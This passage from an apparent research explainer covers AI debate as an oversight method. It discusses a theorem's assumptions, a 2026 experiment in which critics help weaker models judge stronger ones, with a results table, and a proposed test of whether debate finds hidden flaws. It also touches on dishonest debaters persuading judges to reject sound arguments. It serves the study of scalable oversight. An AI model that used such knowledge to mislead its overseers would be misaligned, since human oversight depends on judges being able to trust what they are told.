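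Other assumptions may also be hard to meet. The last round relies on accurate human judgement, and the bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round. With 12 subclaims, that factor is about 69 billion, so dividing an argument into 200 parts in a single round is infeasible. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof uses the correct answers to construct him, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

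An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that its first readers could have missed. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the revised version is dated July 2026.

### A debate experiment without long outputs

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of debate, in which a critic helped a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The team compared debate with consultancy, the same setup without the critic. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached correct verdicts had checked the answer themselves.

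| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

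The gains in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. For the first pairing, the team also tried replacing the critic with a second, independent consultant. This used more computation but didn't significantly improve on ordinary consultancy, so the critic's objections seem to matter more than the extra computation.

These results support having an independent critic, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The outputs were single programs and grids, and the judge only had to decide whether each was correct. A critic can refute a program by giving an input that makes it fail, without finding the faulty line. The score didn't depend on whether anyone located the flaw, and the team says the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their setup.

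The finding that rebuttals added nothing is also specific to this kind of task. In the 200-step example, Bob opens by telling the judge only that the conclusion is wrong, and the debaters locate the mistake in the later rounds. If one critique is enough, the task did not require a long search that debate could shorten.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human and model judges, but their task is to decide which debater is defending the correct answer. A direct test of debate as a way to find flaws would use long arguments, some sound and some with one naturally occurring flaw. The challenger would know whether the conclusion was true but not where any flaw was. The experimenter could measure how often the debate reached the flaw, and how often a dishonest challenger persuaded the judge to reject a sound argument.
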